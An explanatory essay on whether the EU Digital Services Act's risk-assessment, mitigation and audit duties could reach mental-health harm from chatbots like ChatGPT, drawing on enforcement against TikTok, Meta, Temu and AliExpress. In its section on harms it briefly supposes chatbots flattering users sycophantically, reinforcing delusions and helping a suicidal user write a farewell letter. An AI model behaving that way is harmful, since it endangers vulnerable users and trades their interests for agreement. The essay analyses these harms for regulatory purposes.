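# Could the EU's systemic-risk rules for large platforms cover mental health harm from chatbots?

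## What the Digital Services Act requires, and which chatbot harms are in question

The *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, is the European Union's general law on online intermediaries, which are companies that carry, store or help people find information supplied by others. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in December 2020, and it has applied in full since February 2024. Much of it deals with illegal content, advertising and users' complaints. Its strictest part applies only to the largest services, whose operators must look for harm their services may cause, including harm to mental well-being, and act to reduce it.

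Lawmakers had social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind. On 31 August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, the US company OpenAI's chatbot, to this tier as a search engine. It was the first AI chatbot in the tier, Hajdari reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

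### Tiers and threshold

A service's duties under the DSA grow with its role and size. Husovec (2023), in *The DSA's Scope Briefly Explained*, describes tiers of service, starting with infrastructure such as internet access. Above that are hosting services, which store what users give them, and then online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public at their request, as a social network does with a post. "The public" means a potentially unlimited number of people, so email and private messaging do not make a service a platform. Search engines have their own definition. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, identify its core as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites".

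The Act's top tier consists of very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs). Under Article 33 of the text issued by the Council of the EU, a service must have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and the Commission must formally designate it. The threshold corresponds to a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population grows or shrinks by 5% or more. Companies normally supply the user figures. If the Commission relies on other information, the company has ten working days to reply before the decision.

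The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company. They end if the service stays below the threshold for a full year, because the Commission must then withdraw the designation, as it did with the adult site Stripchat in May 2025. In November 2026 the Commission's official list had 28 services, including three search engines: Google Search, Microsoft's Bing and ChatGPT. The Commission reviewed the threshold in November 2025 and found it well suited to a changing market, according to *The European Commission has published its first report under Article 91* by UKE, the Polish communications regulator. The threshold is still based on the number of users, so a chatbot with two million users would fall far short of it even if all of them were lonely teenagers.

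### The yearly cycle

The cycle begins with the risk assessment under Article 34, in which the company must identify, analyse and assess systemic risks in the EU that stem from the design or functioning of its service and related systems, "including algorithmic systems", or from the way people use the service. Article 34 lists four categories of systemic risk without giving a general definition of the term: the spread of illegal content; damage to fundamental rights; damage to public debate, elections and public security; and, in Article 34(1)(d), gender-based violence, harm to public health and to minors, and "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being".

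Those last words are the most direct link between the DSA and mental health, but Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, criticises the listed values as vaguely defined and contestable. Pałka and Ilczuk (2026), in *Social media and mental harms under the Digital Services Act*, find three separate entries for mental harm: the well-being of individuals, mental health as a part of public health, and the fundamental right to mental integrity. Harm to a person's well-being counts only if it is serious. For public health, the article covers "any actual or foreseeable negative effects", so a small increase in loneliness across millions of users might qualify even if no single user suffered badly. Because the effects need only be foreseeable, a company cannot wait for proof of injury before it assesses a risk.

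In the assessment, the company must weigh how severe and how probable each risk is. It must examine how its recommender systems "and any other relevant algorithmic system" affect the risks, along with its content moderation, terms of use, advertising and data handling. A recommender system automatically selects or ranks what a user sees, as in a video feed. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, published its first yearly overview of systemic risks in November 2025, and risks to mental well-being were among those that recurred. Pingen (2026), in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, notes the Board's view that systemic risks concern design, functioning and large-scale effects rather than individual pieces of content. A single harmful chatbot conversation would therefore matter mainly as evidence of how the service works.

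The first assessment is due on the day the extra duties start, and a new one is due at least once a year after that. The company must also do one before it launches any function "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks, which matters for products that change every few weeks. For example, if a company planned to let its chatbot remember every past conversation, and that change was likely to have a critical impact on users' mental well-being, it would have to assess the risks before the launch. The Commission is investigating whether the social network X made such an assessment before it deployed functions of the AI tool Grok.

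Article 35 requires the company to mitigate the risks it has found with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and tailored to those risks. The company must also consider how the measures affect fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. The article lists options, including changing the design or features of the service, testing and adapting algorithms, strengthening internal supervision, giving users more information, and adding age checks or parental controls. None of these is compulsory in every case. The Commission can publish guidelines recommending measures, but the company makes the first choice, based on a risk assessment it wrote itself.

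Article 37 requires companies to pay for an independent audit, at least once a year, of whether they comply with their duties under the DSA. Companies pick their own auditors (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). To limit the conflict of interest, an audit firm may not sell the company other services on the same matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. Its fee may not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years. The auditors give an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is simply "positive", they add recommendations, and the company has one month to report how it will act on them or justify not following them. If the auditors could not examine something, they must explain why.

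Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommender system they use, at least one option that does not rely on profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests or health. The European Commission's *The Digital Services Act* gives a chronological feed on a social network as an example of a non-profiled option.

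Under Article 40, the Commission and the national regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator, can demand the data they need to check compliance and require the company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. The company must also give researchers who meet certain conditions, including those at non-profit organisations, access without undue delay to data that anyone can see on the service. For non-public data, researchers need approval from the regulator in the country where the company is established, which for OpenAI is Ireland. To be approved, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU or the adequacy of the measures against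 them.

The company has 15 days to object to a request for non-public data. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously weaken the security of the service or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. In either case it must propose an alternative, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide.

Under Article 42, the company must send the regulators its risk assessment, its mitigation measures and the audit report as soon as each is complete. It must publish these documents, together with its response to the auditors, within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove passages from the published versions that would reveal confidential information, endanger the security of the service, undermine public security or harm users, but it must give the regulators the full text and its reasons for each removal.

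The European Commission designated the first group of services in April 2023. Their duties began that August, and their audits were due a year later. The reports had to be published by 25 November 2024, according to the DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports*. On the same schedule, the first compulsory public reports on ChatGPT would appear around April 2028. They need not include the assessment that OpenAI must complete by January 2027, because the Commission only encourages companies to publish their first-year assessments.

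Alongside this cycle, very large services must follow Commission decisions in a crisis (Article 36), keep a public archive of advertisements (Article 39) and maintain an independent compliance department (Article 41). The Commission, which has the main responsibility for supervising these services, can request information, interview staff and inspect premises. If it suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings and issue preliminary findings, which provisionally state what is wrong. The company may reply to these findings. The case may end with binding promises from the company or with a non-compliance decision, which is the final finding of a breach. Such a decision can carry a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide yearly turnover, according to the European Commission, and the company can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

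### The harms in question

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a great deal of text to compose a reply piece by piece. People use chatbots for recipes and tax forms, and also to talk about themselves. A companion chatbot is one that its maker designs or markets as a friend, partner or confidant. General-purpose chatbots can take on the same role without being marketed that way, and the most discussed case of mental harm involves one of them, OpenAI's model GPT-4o.

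Four kinds of harm are at issue. The most acute is mishandling a suicidal crisis. For example, a man writes that he means to kill himself tonight, and the chatbot helps him word a farewell letter instead of urging him to call a crisis line. Another is reinforcing a delusion, as when a woman believes her neighbours send her coded signals through their lights, and the chatbot supplies meanings when she asks it to decode them.

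Emotional dependence develops more slowly. The term here means relying on a chatbot for emotional support in a way that harms the user's well-being, relationships or obligations. A student might miss classes, for example, because she cannot break off the conversation. Displacement is the loss of human contact or care that the chatbot replaces. A man with worsening depression might put off seeing a doctor because nightly chats make his days bearable. This can happen even if he isn't attached to the chatbot, because it is free and always available. Death and psychosis are serious on any reading of Article 34. It is harder to say when the consequences of dependence and displacement become serious, and to separate the chatbot's effect from the user's existing problems.

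Two properties of chatbots, sycophancy and memory, can make all four worse. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly. Memory lets a chatbot use stored facts about a user or earlier conversations to shape later answers. This can help, for instance when the chatbot takes into account a past suicide attempt that the user mentioned weeks earlier, but it can also carry a false belief from one conversation into the next.

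### Ranking and writing

Harm on a social network usually comes from content that users post and the platform spreads. For example, someone posts a video that praises starving oneself, and the platform's recommender system shows it to thousands of girls. The DSA fits such cases. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describe platforms as services that store and spread what users provide, so the law's tools deal with user content. Users can report the video, moderators can remove it, engineers can rank it lower, and researchers can find it and count its views.

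A chatbot composes its own answers, for one person, in private. It wrote the sentence that confirmed the woman's belief about the lights, and no other user has seen it. It may answer the same question differently for someone else, or for her a day later. There is no post to take down and no view count, and the harm may come from how a conversation drifts over several weeks rather than from any single answer. ChatGPT is slightly closer to a service that carries other people's content when it searches the web, because an algorithm then selects among their pages, though the user receives one synthesised answer instead of a ranked list, as Olaizola Rosenblat observes. But a reply to someone who writes about wanting to die may not draw on any web page.

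The DSA's wording can be read either way on whether it covers a chatbot's own answers. Its provisions on dissemination, content moderation and recommender systems presuppose content that comes from elsewhere and reaches an audience. The opening of Article 34, which refers to the design and functioning of a service and its algorithmic systems, contains no such condition. Can duties written for services that rank and spread other people's content cover the mental health harm that a chatbot's own answers may cause? And would the yearly cycle of assessment, audit and publication reveal and reduce that harm?

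## TikTok, Meta, Temu and AliExpress: when a risk assessment is judged inadequate

Companies write their own risk assessments, so Articles 34 and 35 have little force unless the Commission is willing to reject poor ones. By the summer of 2026 it had fined two companies under these articles, the online marketplaces Temu and AliExpress, both over illegal products. It had also issued preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, over harm to users' mental well-being. Its quickest case was an early one about a spin-off app.

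### TikTok Lite

In spring 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a slimmer version of its app, in France and Spain. Its reward scheme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for rewards such as shopping vouchers. The Commission suspected that the scheme could be addictive, especially for children. It gave TikTok 24 hours to submit the risk assessment that the DSA requires before such a launch, and TikTok missed the deadline.

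On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened formal proceedings and said it intended to suspend the scheme while it investigated. TikTok paused the scheme two days later. It then offered to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently and not to launch another scheme that would get around this promise. The Commission made these commitments binding on 5 August 2024, 105 days after opening the case.

The Commission imposed no fine and never had to show that the rewards had harmed anyone. The missing assessment was enough to start the case, and TikTok could give up the scheme without changing its main product. A company that added a companion mode to its chatbot without assessing it first could face the same kind of case, provided the new mode was likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. Existing features are harder to deal with, because the company will have some assessment to show and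 may depend on those features for income.

### Addictive design on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook

The case against TikTok's main app has moved much more slowly. The Commission opened it on 19 February 2024 and issued preliminary findings on addictive design on 6 February 2026. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, describes this as the first enforcement action against a platform's harmful design itself, although TikTok Lite's rewards were also a design feature.

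The Commission named four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. It argued that a constant supply of new content rewards users, feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's risk assessment disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it.

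Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that TikTok was "by far" the platform that 13- to 18-year-olds in the EU used most after midnight, and that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on it (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*). These figures measure use and do not show that TikTok causes harm. A girl who scrolls at one in the morning may have opened the app because she could not sleep. But the Commission's complaint about the assessment is only that TikTok should have examined such patterns and did not.

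TikTok had pointed to its screen-time tools and parental controls. The Commission considered the screen-time tools too weak because they are easy to dismiss and introduce little friction. Parental controls may not work either, because parents need time and skill to set them up. The Commission concluded that TikTok "needs to change the basic design of its service", for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting its recommender system. Edward Taelman, a partner at the law firm Crowell & Moring, told Daher that the Commission was in effect asking for a less attractive app.

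The Commission drew its evidence from TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, and the company's answers to repeated requests for information. It also reviewed the scientific literature and interviewed experts, including some in behavioural addiction. It did not mention any new experiment on users, so its argument seems to combine TikTok's own data with general research on compulsive use.

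On 10 July 2026 the Commission reached almost the same view of Instagram and Facebook. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded available information about minors' night-time use and failed to consider how optimising formats such as short-video reels could lead to excessive use. Meta switches on some time-management tools for teenagers by default, but the Commission found that users can easily dismiss these too. It was also not satisfied with the tips and mental health links that Meta keeps on a separate "safety centre" page. It wants autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, effective breaks and a recommender system that is "less engagement-oriented". On this reasoning, a break reminder that users click away or a help page that they never visit would hardly be enough to address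 the risk of emotional dependence on a chatbot.

*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every means available. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, Meta disagreed with separate April 2026 findings about children under 13 but said it would continue to engage constructively.

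TikTok could be fined up to 6% of annual turnover, but estimates of that ceiling depend on whether they use TikTok's turnover or that of its parent company, ByteDance. Negreiro and Anaç put TikTok's own turnover at over €30 billion in 2025, which would make the ceiling about €1.8 billion. Stokel-Walker refers to ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for a turnover of $186 billion that year, and 6% of that would be about $11 billion.

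Neither the TikTok case nor the Meta case is known to have ended in a final decision. TikTok's was still open in mid-November 2026, nine months after the findings on addictive design. Meta's was at the preliminary stage in August, when Chapman (2026) reviewed the Commission's cases in *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*.

### Rabbit holes

The Commission issued further findings against TikTok on 6 November 2026, this time about the recommender system behind its main feed, "For You". The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more similar videos the system recommends, a pattern known as a rabbit hole. This can harm users' mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*.

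*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes the investigation as officials explained it to journalists. They obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They said they had not needed the exact algorithm. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day", because their case was about repetition. They kept their methods secret so that platforms could not game the tests. TikTok can examine and contest the evidence, but outside researchers cannot yet judge how good the tests were.

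The officials also dismissed TikTok's remedies. The Commission considers TikTok's "dispersion" techniques, which break up series of similar videos, ineffective. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want rather than on signals such as how long they watch a video. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see.

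In its 2025 risk report, TikTok acknowledged that repeated exposure to what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when each video complies with its rules. As Isola (2026) describes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the company gave a single set of ratings to a broad category that also included extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the category's severity medium-high and its probability "likely", and it judged that its safeguards reduced the overall risk from medium-high to medium. A reader cannot tell how much Concentrated Content contributed to any of these ratings.

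The evidence for the lower rating was also weak. TikTok cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the videos in a rabbit hole usually break no rule. Isola points out that removals therefore do not show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok did not disclose how much repetition its dispersion system allows, and it reported how many people had used its user tools but not whether the tools had helped.

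This case is the closest of the platform cases to the slow harms of chatbots. Each video may be innocuous, just as each reply in a long conversation may be kind and reasonable, and the damage may come from the accumulation. The Commission's approach doesn't require finding a forbidden item, but it does require a system that selects items. The remedy it asks for, recommendations based on stated preferences, has no obvious equivalent for a chatbot that writes its own replies. Following stated preferences might not protect a lonely user anyway, since he may well ask for a warmer chatbot.

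### Temu and AliExpress

On 28 May 2026, the European Commission fined Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace, €200 million, the first fine for an inadequate risk assessment. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu based its 2024 assessment on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own marketplace, and seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods. It also did not properly examine how its recommender systems and influencer promotion programmes could spread those goods.

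The Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products to check how common illegal goods were. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed safety risks of medium to high severity, because they contained chemicals above the legal limits or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Data from customs and market surveillance authorities also showed high rates of non-compliance.

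The May decision dealt only with Temu's risk assessment. On 17 November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Temu's safeguards were also inadequate, with ineffective product checks, weak content moderation and an ineffective system of sanctions (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). The Commission can therefore fine a company for a poor assessment before deciding whether the company's safeguards work.

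AliExpress, owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, received a larger fine of €550 million on 20 July 2026. It had failed to diligently assess the risk of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products and to take effective measures against it, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The faults in the assessment concerned inadequate staffing, the influence of the recommender and advertising systems, and flawed measurement, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AliExpress handed €550 million DSA fine* (2026). The measures fell short because traders were able to bypass a control system and offer goods that later turned out to be counterfeit.

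Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026) reports that the Commission considered the nature, seriousness and duration of the breaches and the number of users affected when it set the fine. AliExpress had 193 million European users in 2025, according to Jahangir's *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (2026). The Commission reduced the fine somewhat because the DSA was still fairly new, but that argument will be weaker by the time it judges an assessment of ChatGPT.

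Both companies called their fines disproportionate. Temu said it was considering an appeal, and AliExpress reportedly intends to bring one, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026). The EU courts may therefore still change the standard the Commission applied.

### The standard for an adequate assessment

When she announced the Temu fine, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, said that risk assessments "are not box‐ticking exercises". She criticised Temu's assessment for underestimating concrete risks and for being unspecific, poorly evidenced and incomplete. Her criticism, the AliExpress decision and the findings on TikTok and Meta together show fairly clearly what the Commission expects.

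A risk assessment has to be specific to the service. Temu's failed because it described the risks of online retail in general. OpenAI's would have the same problem if it summarised academic studies of AI companions but didn't cover how people in the EU use ChatGPT when they are distressed.

The company also needs solid evidence, including evidence it might prefer not to look for. The Commission expected Temu to use public reports and testing. In the addictive-design cases, it expected TikTok and Meta to consider how minors use their services at night. Lewis Silkin concludes that platforms need "robust evidence and meaningful metrics", and a metric is meaningful only if it measures the harm in question. TikTok's removal figures did not measure the harm from rabbit holes. Counting how often a chatbot displayed a crisis line would be similarly inadequate, because the count would not show how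 many users in crisis never saw the message, or what the chatbot wrote to them afterwards.

It is less clear how comprehensive an assessment must be. The Commission faulted Meta for leaving out particular features, and TikTok's single rating for several different harms suggests that mentioning a risk is not enough. For chatbots, this would mean analysing suicidal crises, delusions, emotional dependence and displacement separately, since a safeguard against one may do nothing about another. For example, a filter that detects talk of suicide will not detect that a cheerful user has stopped seeing her friends.

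Finally, the company must examine how its own design makes a risk worse. For Temu this meant its recommender systems and influencer programmes, and for TikTok and Meta it meant the endless personalised feed. For a chatbot, the obvious candidates are sycophancy and memory. Temu is an imperfect analogy, because the Commission criticised it for failing to assess how its design could spread illegal products, which is not the risk a sycophantic chatbot poses. The Commission's reasoning in the addictive-design cases against TikTok and Meta carries over more easily, because it concerns what the design does to the user, but it has not yet appeared in a final decision.

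### Action plans and the monitoring trustee

Chapman doubts that fines alone will make platforms safer. He points out that Meta takes in $650 million a day, so a fine as large as AliExpress's would cost it roughly one day's revenue. But after a non-compliance decision on the duties of very large services, Article 75 also requires the company to submit an action plan for ending the breach. The plan must provide for an independent audit of the promised measures.

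Temu and AliExpress each had three months to submit a plan. The European Board for Digital Services then has one month to give its opinion, and the Commission has another month to decide and set a reasonable deadline for carrying out the plan. CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros* describes the same steps for AliExpress as the Commission did for Temu. If a company does not comply, the Commission can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

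The Commission accepted Temu's plan on 26 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu promised a risk analysis tailored to its platform and "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures reduce the risk. Temu will also examine the limits of its content moderation, whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods, and how sellers manipulate its features. It has four months to carry out the plan and must produce an interim assessment covering the six months up to 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026). The immediate remedy for an inadequate risk assessment is therefore a better assessment, which should be ready around the end of February 2027. AliExpress's plan was due on 20 October 2026, and on the same timetable the Commission should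 decide on it around 20 December.

AliExpress also has a monitoring trustee, set up at an earlier stage of its case. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act* reports that on 18 June 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from the company on some of the matters under investigation and issued preliminary findings. Those findings later led to the fine. Chapman notes that the commitments set up the trustee and sees this as an emerging model of oversight borrowed from financial services. EU merger control uses similar trustees, independent people or firms that monitor whether a company keeps its promises and report to the Commission. A yearly auditor, by contrast, gives an opinion on the year only after it has ended.

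A trustee could be useful for a chatbot because companies change their models often, and someone who follows the changes as they happen could check whether an update has undone an earlier safeguard. But a trustee needs something definite to monitor. Temu, for example, can count illegal listings before and after a change. Chapman wants the Commission to demand measurable targets for user safety tools too, and to have independent monitors check the outcomes. For mental health, the Commission would first have to decide which outcomes matter.

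### Products and psychological harm

Both fines under Articles 34 and 35 concern goods, possibly because the safety of goods is easier to test than psychological harm. Anyone can buy a charger and have a laboratory test it against a legal safety limit. Loneliness cannot be tested this way, and psychological harm may take months to develop and usually has several causes. The DSA also does not define well-being, as Nina Baranowska and Gianclaudio Malgieri observe in Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026).

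They propose to measure it indirectly. A regulator would assess how a design captures attention by looking at how long people stay, how much control they lose over that time, what content they see and how they respond to it. It would then ask whether the design harms their autonomy, mental health or participation in social life. This doesn't require a clinical diagnosis, because a feature that predictably makes a meaningful share of users stay longer than they intended has damaged their autonomy even if few become ill.

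The proposal suits feeds better than chatbots. Someone who spends six hours with ChatGPT may be writing software, while a person in a suicidal crisis could receive a disastrous answer within ten minutes. Time spent is also weak evidence of cause, since much of the research that Baranowska and Malgieri cite links heavy use to low mood without showing which came first.

Testing can settle part of the matter. Amnesty International, in research described by Dittmer, found that a child's account on TikTok could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some with suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. Such tests show what a user would see, but not how it would affect her. Companies can also study effects by withholding a safeguard from some users and comparing them with the rest. TikTok did this with design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, according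 to an internal review that Martin mentions. About 10% of users, including a 16-year-old who later took his own life, did not get the changes. Such comparisons can provide good evidence of effects, but withholding a safeguard from vulnerable people is hard to defend.

The acute harms from chatbots resemble the chargers more than the endless feeds, because a regulator can test for them directly. A tester can pose as a user with delusions or in a suicidal crisis, record the reply, and repeat the test hundreds of times, in every official EU language and after both short and long conversations. Psychiatrists can then judge the replies, much as they helped the Commission judge TikTok's videos. They can identify a dangerous reply, such as a farewell letter written for a suicidal user, before anyone is injured. But emotional dependence and displacement develop in real people over time, so a regulator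 would need company data or long studies to detect them.

The evidence the Commission needs also depends on which duty it enforces. To show a breach of Article 34, it can use documents to prove that a company ignored relevant data or rated a risk without evidence. Scientific disagreement is a poor excuse for either failure, because uncertainty about a serious harm is a reason to investigate it. Article 35 is harder to enforce. If the Commission demands that a company switch off a feature, it needs good grounds to believe that the feature contributes to the harm and that removing it would be proportionate.

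The legal basis for such demands is also contested. In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan argues that a public authority may impose sanctions only under rules whose application a company could foresee. Articles 34 and 35 do not mention autoplay or infinite scroll, and although the Commission can issue guidelines on specific risks, it has issued none on addictive design as a systemic risk. Morgan expects this gap to weaken the Commission's case considerably in court, and he regards the findings mainly as an opening move in a negotiation.

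Morgan has a point that the remedies were hard to foresee, but he overstates the surprise. Recital 83 of the DSA lists interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions as a source of risk to well-being, so Meta and TikTok had reason to study compulsive use. They could not have learned from it that autoplay must be off by default. A chatbot maker would find it harder to foresee specific demands, because neither the articles nor the recitals mention sycophancy or memory. Guidelines on these features, issued before the first enforcement case, would make that case easier to defend in court.

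### How long the cases took

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Outcome | Time from opening to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards | 22 April 2024 | None | Binding commitments, 5 August 2024 | 3.5 months |
| Temu, risk assessment | 31 October 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million fine, 28 May 2026 | 19 months |
| AliExpress, assessment and mitigation | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | €550 million fine, 20 July 2026 | 28 months |
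| TikTok, addictive design | 19 February 2024 | 6 February 2026 | No final decision by mid-November 2026 | Open |
| TikTok, rabbit holes | 19 February 2024 | 6 November 2026 | No final decision by mid-November 2026 | Open |
| Instagram and Facebook, addictive design | 16 May 2024 | 10 July 2026 | Still preliminary in August 2026 | Open |

The Commission took about nine months to reach preliminary findings on Temu's assessment and 15 months on AliExpress's. On addictive design it took almost 24 months for TikTok and 26 for Meta, and on rabbit holes more than 32. Psychological harm has taken longer to investigate than unsafe goods, although some of the delay may be because this kind of investigation was new. Officials told Martin that they had spent two and a half years building up their investigative tools. They could presumably use these tools again, though it is less certain that the tools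 would work on private conversations with a chatbot.

The European Commission took about ten months to go from preliminary findings to a fine for Temu, 13 for AliExpress and 17 for the social network X, whose case concerned transparency. At that pace, a decision on TikTok's addictive design would come between December 2026 and July 2027, and one on Meta between May and December 2027, though appeals could add years.

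Consumer law was no faster at resolving one related problem. In November 2024 the Commission and national authorities objected to features on Temu that forced shoppers to play games such as "spin the wheel". Temu agreed to end them only in November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026).

Dittmer blames the DSA's slowness on its reliance on companies' own reports, which leaves regulators to prove a breach without clear standards. She wants binding design standards that companies would have to prove they meet. The delay would be a particular problem for chatbots. If the Commission opened a case over ChatGPT's first risk assessment when it was due in January 2027, it would reach a decision in August 2028 at the pace of the Temu case. At the pace of the AliExpress case, it would decide in May 2029, and OpenAI would probably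 have replaced the model in question several times by then.

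## The first published risk reports and audits

The Commission's cases take years, so outsiders learn how very large services handle mental health risk mainly from the companies' own risk reports and the opinions of the auditors they hire. Companies published the first set in November 2024 and the second in late 2025. Part of the third set was still missing on 1 December 2026.

### How an audit works

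The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules for audits. A company may hire one or more audit firms, and a firm may bring in subcontractors for skills it lacks, such as testing algorithms. Every firm and subcontractor must be independent of the company, but they can meet the expertise requirement jointly. The ban on selling the company other services extends to advice on DSA compliance and one-off tests of its moderation systems, but a firm that audits the company's accounts may still carry out the DSA audit.

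The first audit period starts when the extra duties do, so ChatGPT's will start in January 2027. Auditors must finish the first report within a year of the period's start. Each later period starts when the previous one ends.

Before the auditors begin, the company must describe its internal controls (its own checks on whether it complies) and the benchmarks it uses for them. The auditors base their criteria on these benchmarks. Suppose a video app wants to protect teenagers' sleep and sets a benchmark of showing each of them a reminder at 10 p.m. The auditors can check whether the reminder appears. If they think the benchmark is poor, they can say so in a remark and still conclude that the company complied.

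The auditors then estimate the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion on each duty and choose methods to reduce it. The company must give them access to its data, staff, premises and test environments. For every duty, they must test the internal controls and analyse evidence such as logs, technical documents and interviews. They must test the algorithms only if they have reasonable doubts or consider it necessary. The regulation mentions chat functions built on language models as an example. Auditors should look at the company's controls first and, particularly if those are weak, combine several methods, including tests in simulated environments.

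If the auditors use a sample, it must be representative. They must consider changes to the service during the year, how the service personalises what people see and, where appropriate, groups such as minors. They must also justify the sample size in their report.

For Article 34, the auditors must examine how the company identified each risk, how it judged the risk's severity and probability, what sources it used, and whether it tested its assumptions with the people most affected. For Article 35, they must assess whether the company's measures are effective, partly by comparing how it dealt with a risk before and after introducing them. In principle, the auditors of the video app should therefore also check whether teenagers slept more after the app introduced the reminder.

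The auditors reach a separate conclusion on every duty. Each conclusion requires "reasonable" assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence, and the auditors withhold it if they cannot reach that level. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that sends some notices late could get the same overall opinion as one that ignores the risk of self-harm. The company replies to the auditors' recommendations in an audit implementation report.

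### The opinions so far

Some results of the 2026 round are already public. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a dispute between the adult site Pornhub and its auditor, FTI Consulting. Pornhub refuses to verify ages site-wide because it thinks this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected that reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row.

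KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives a full count of audit opinions for the 2025 round. KPMG audits very large services itself, so it has an interest in how the audit system is perceived. Of 23 services, 19 received a negative overall opinion. Stripchat's was positive and Snapchat's positive with comments, while the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. Conclusions on individual duties were much more favourable, with 79% positive, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative, compared with 11% negative a year earlier.

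On systemic risk, the auditors were seldom negative and often had comments:

| Duty, 2025 round | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how design, algorithms and other factors affect them, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Mitigate them, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

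There are so few services that 5% is one service and 9% is two. Most of the comments were requests for better documentation, especially of how companies assess new products and functions. KPMG also found that companies still had trouble linking their safeguards to anything measurable.

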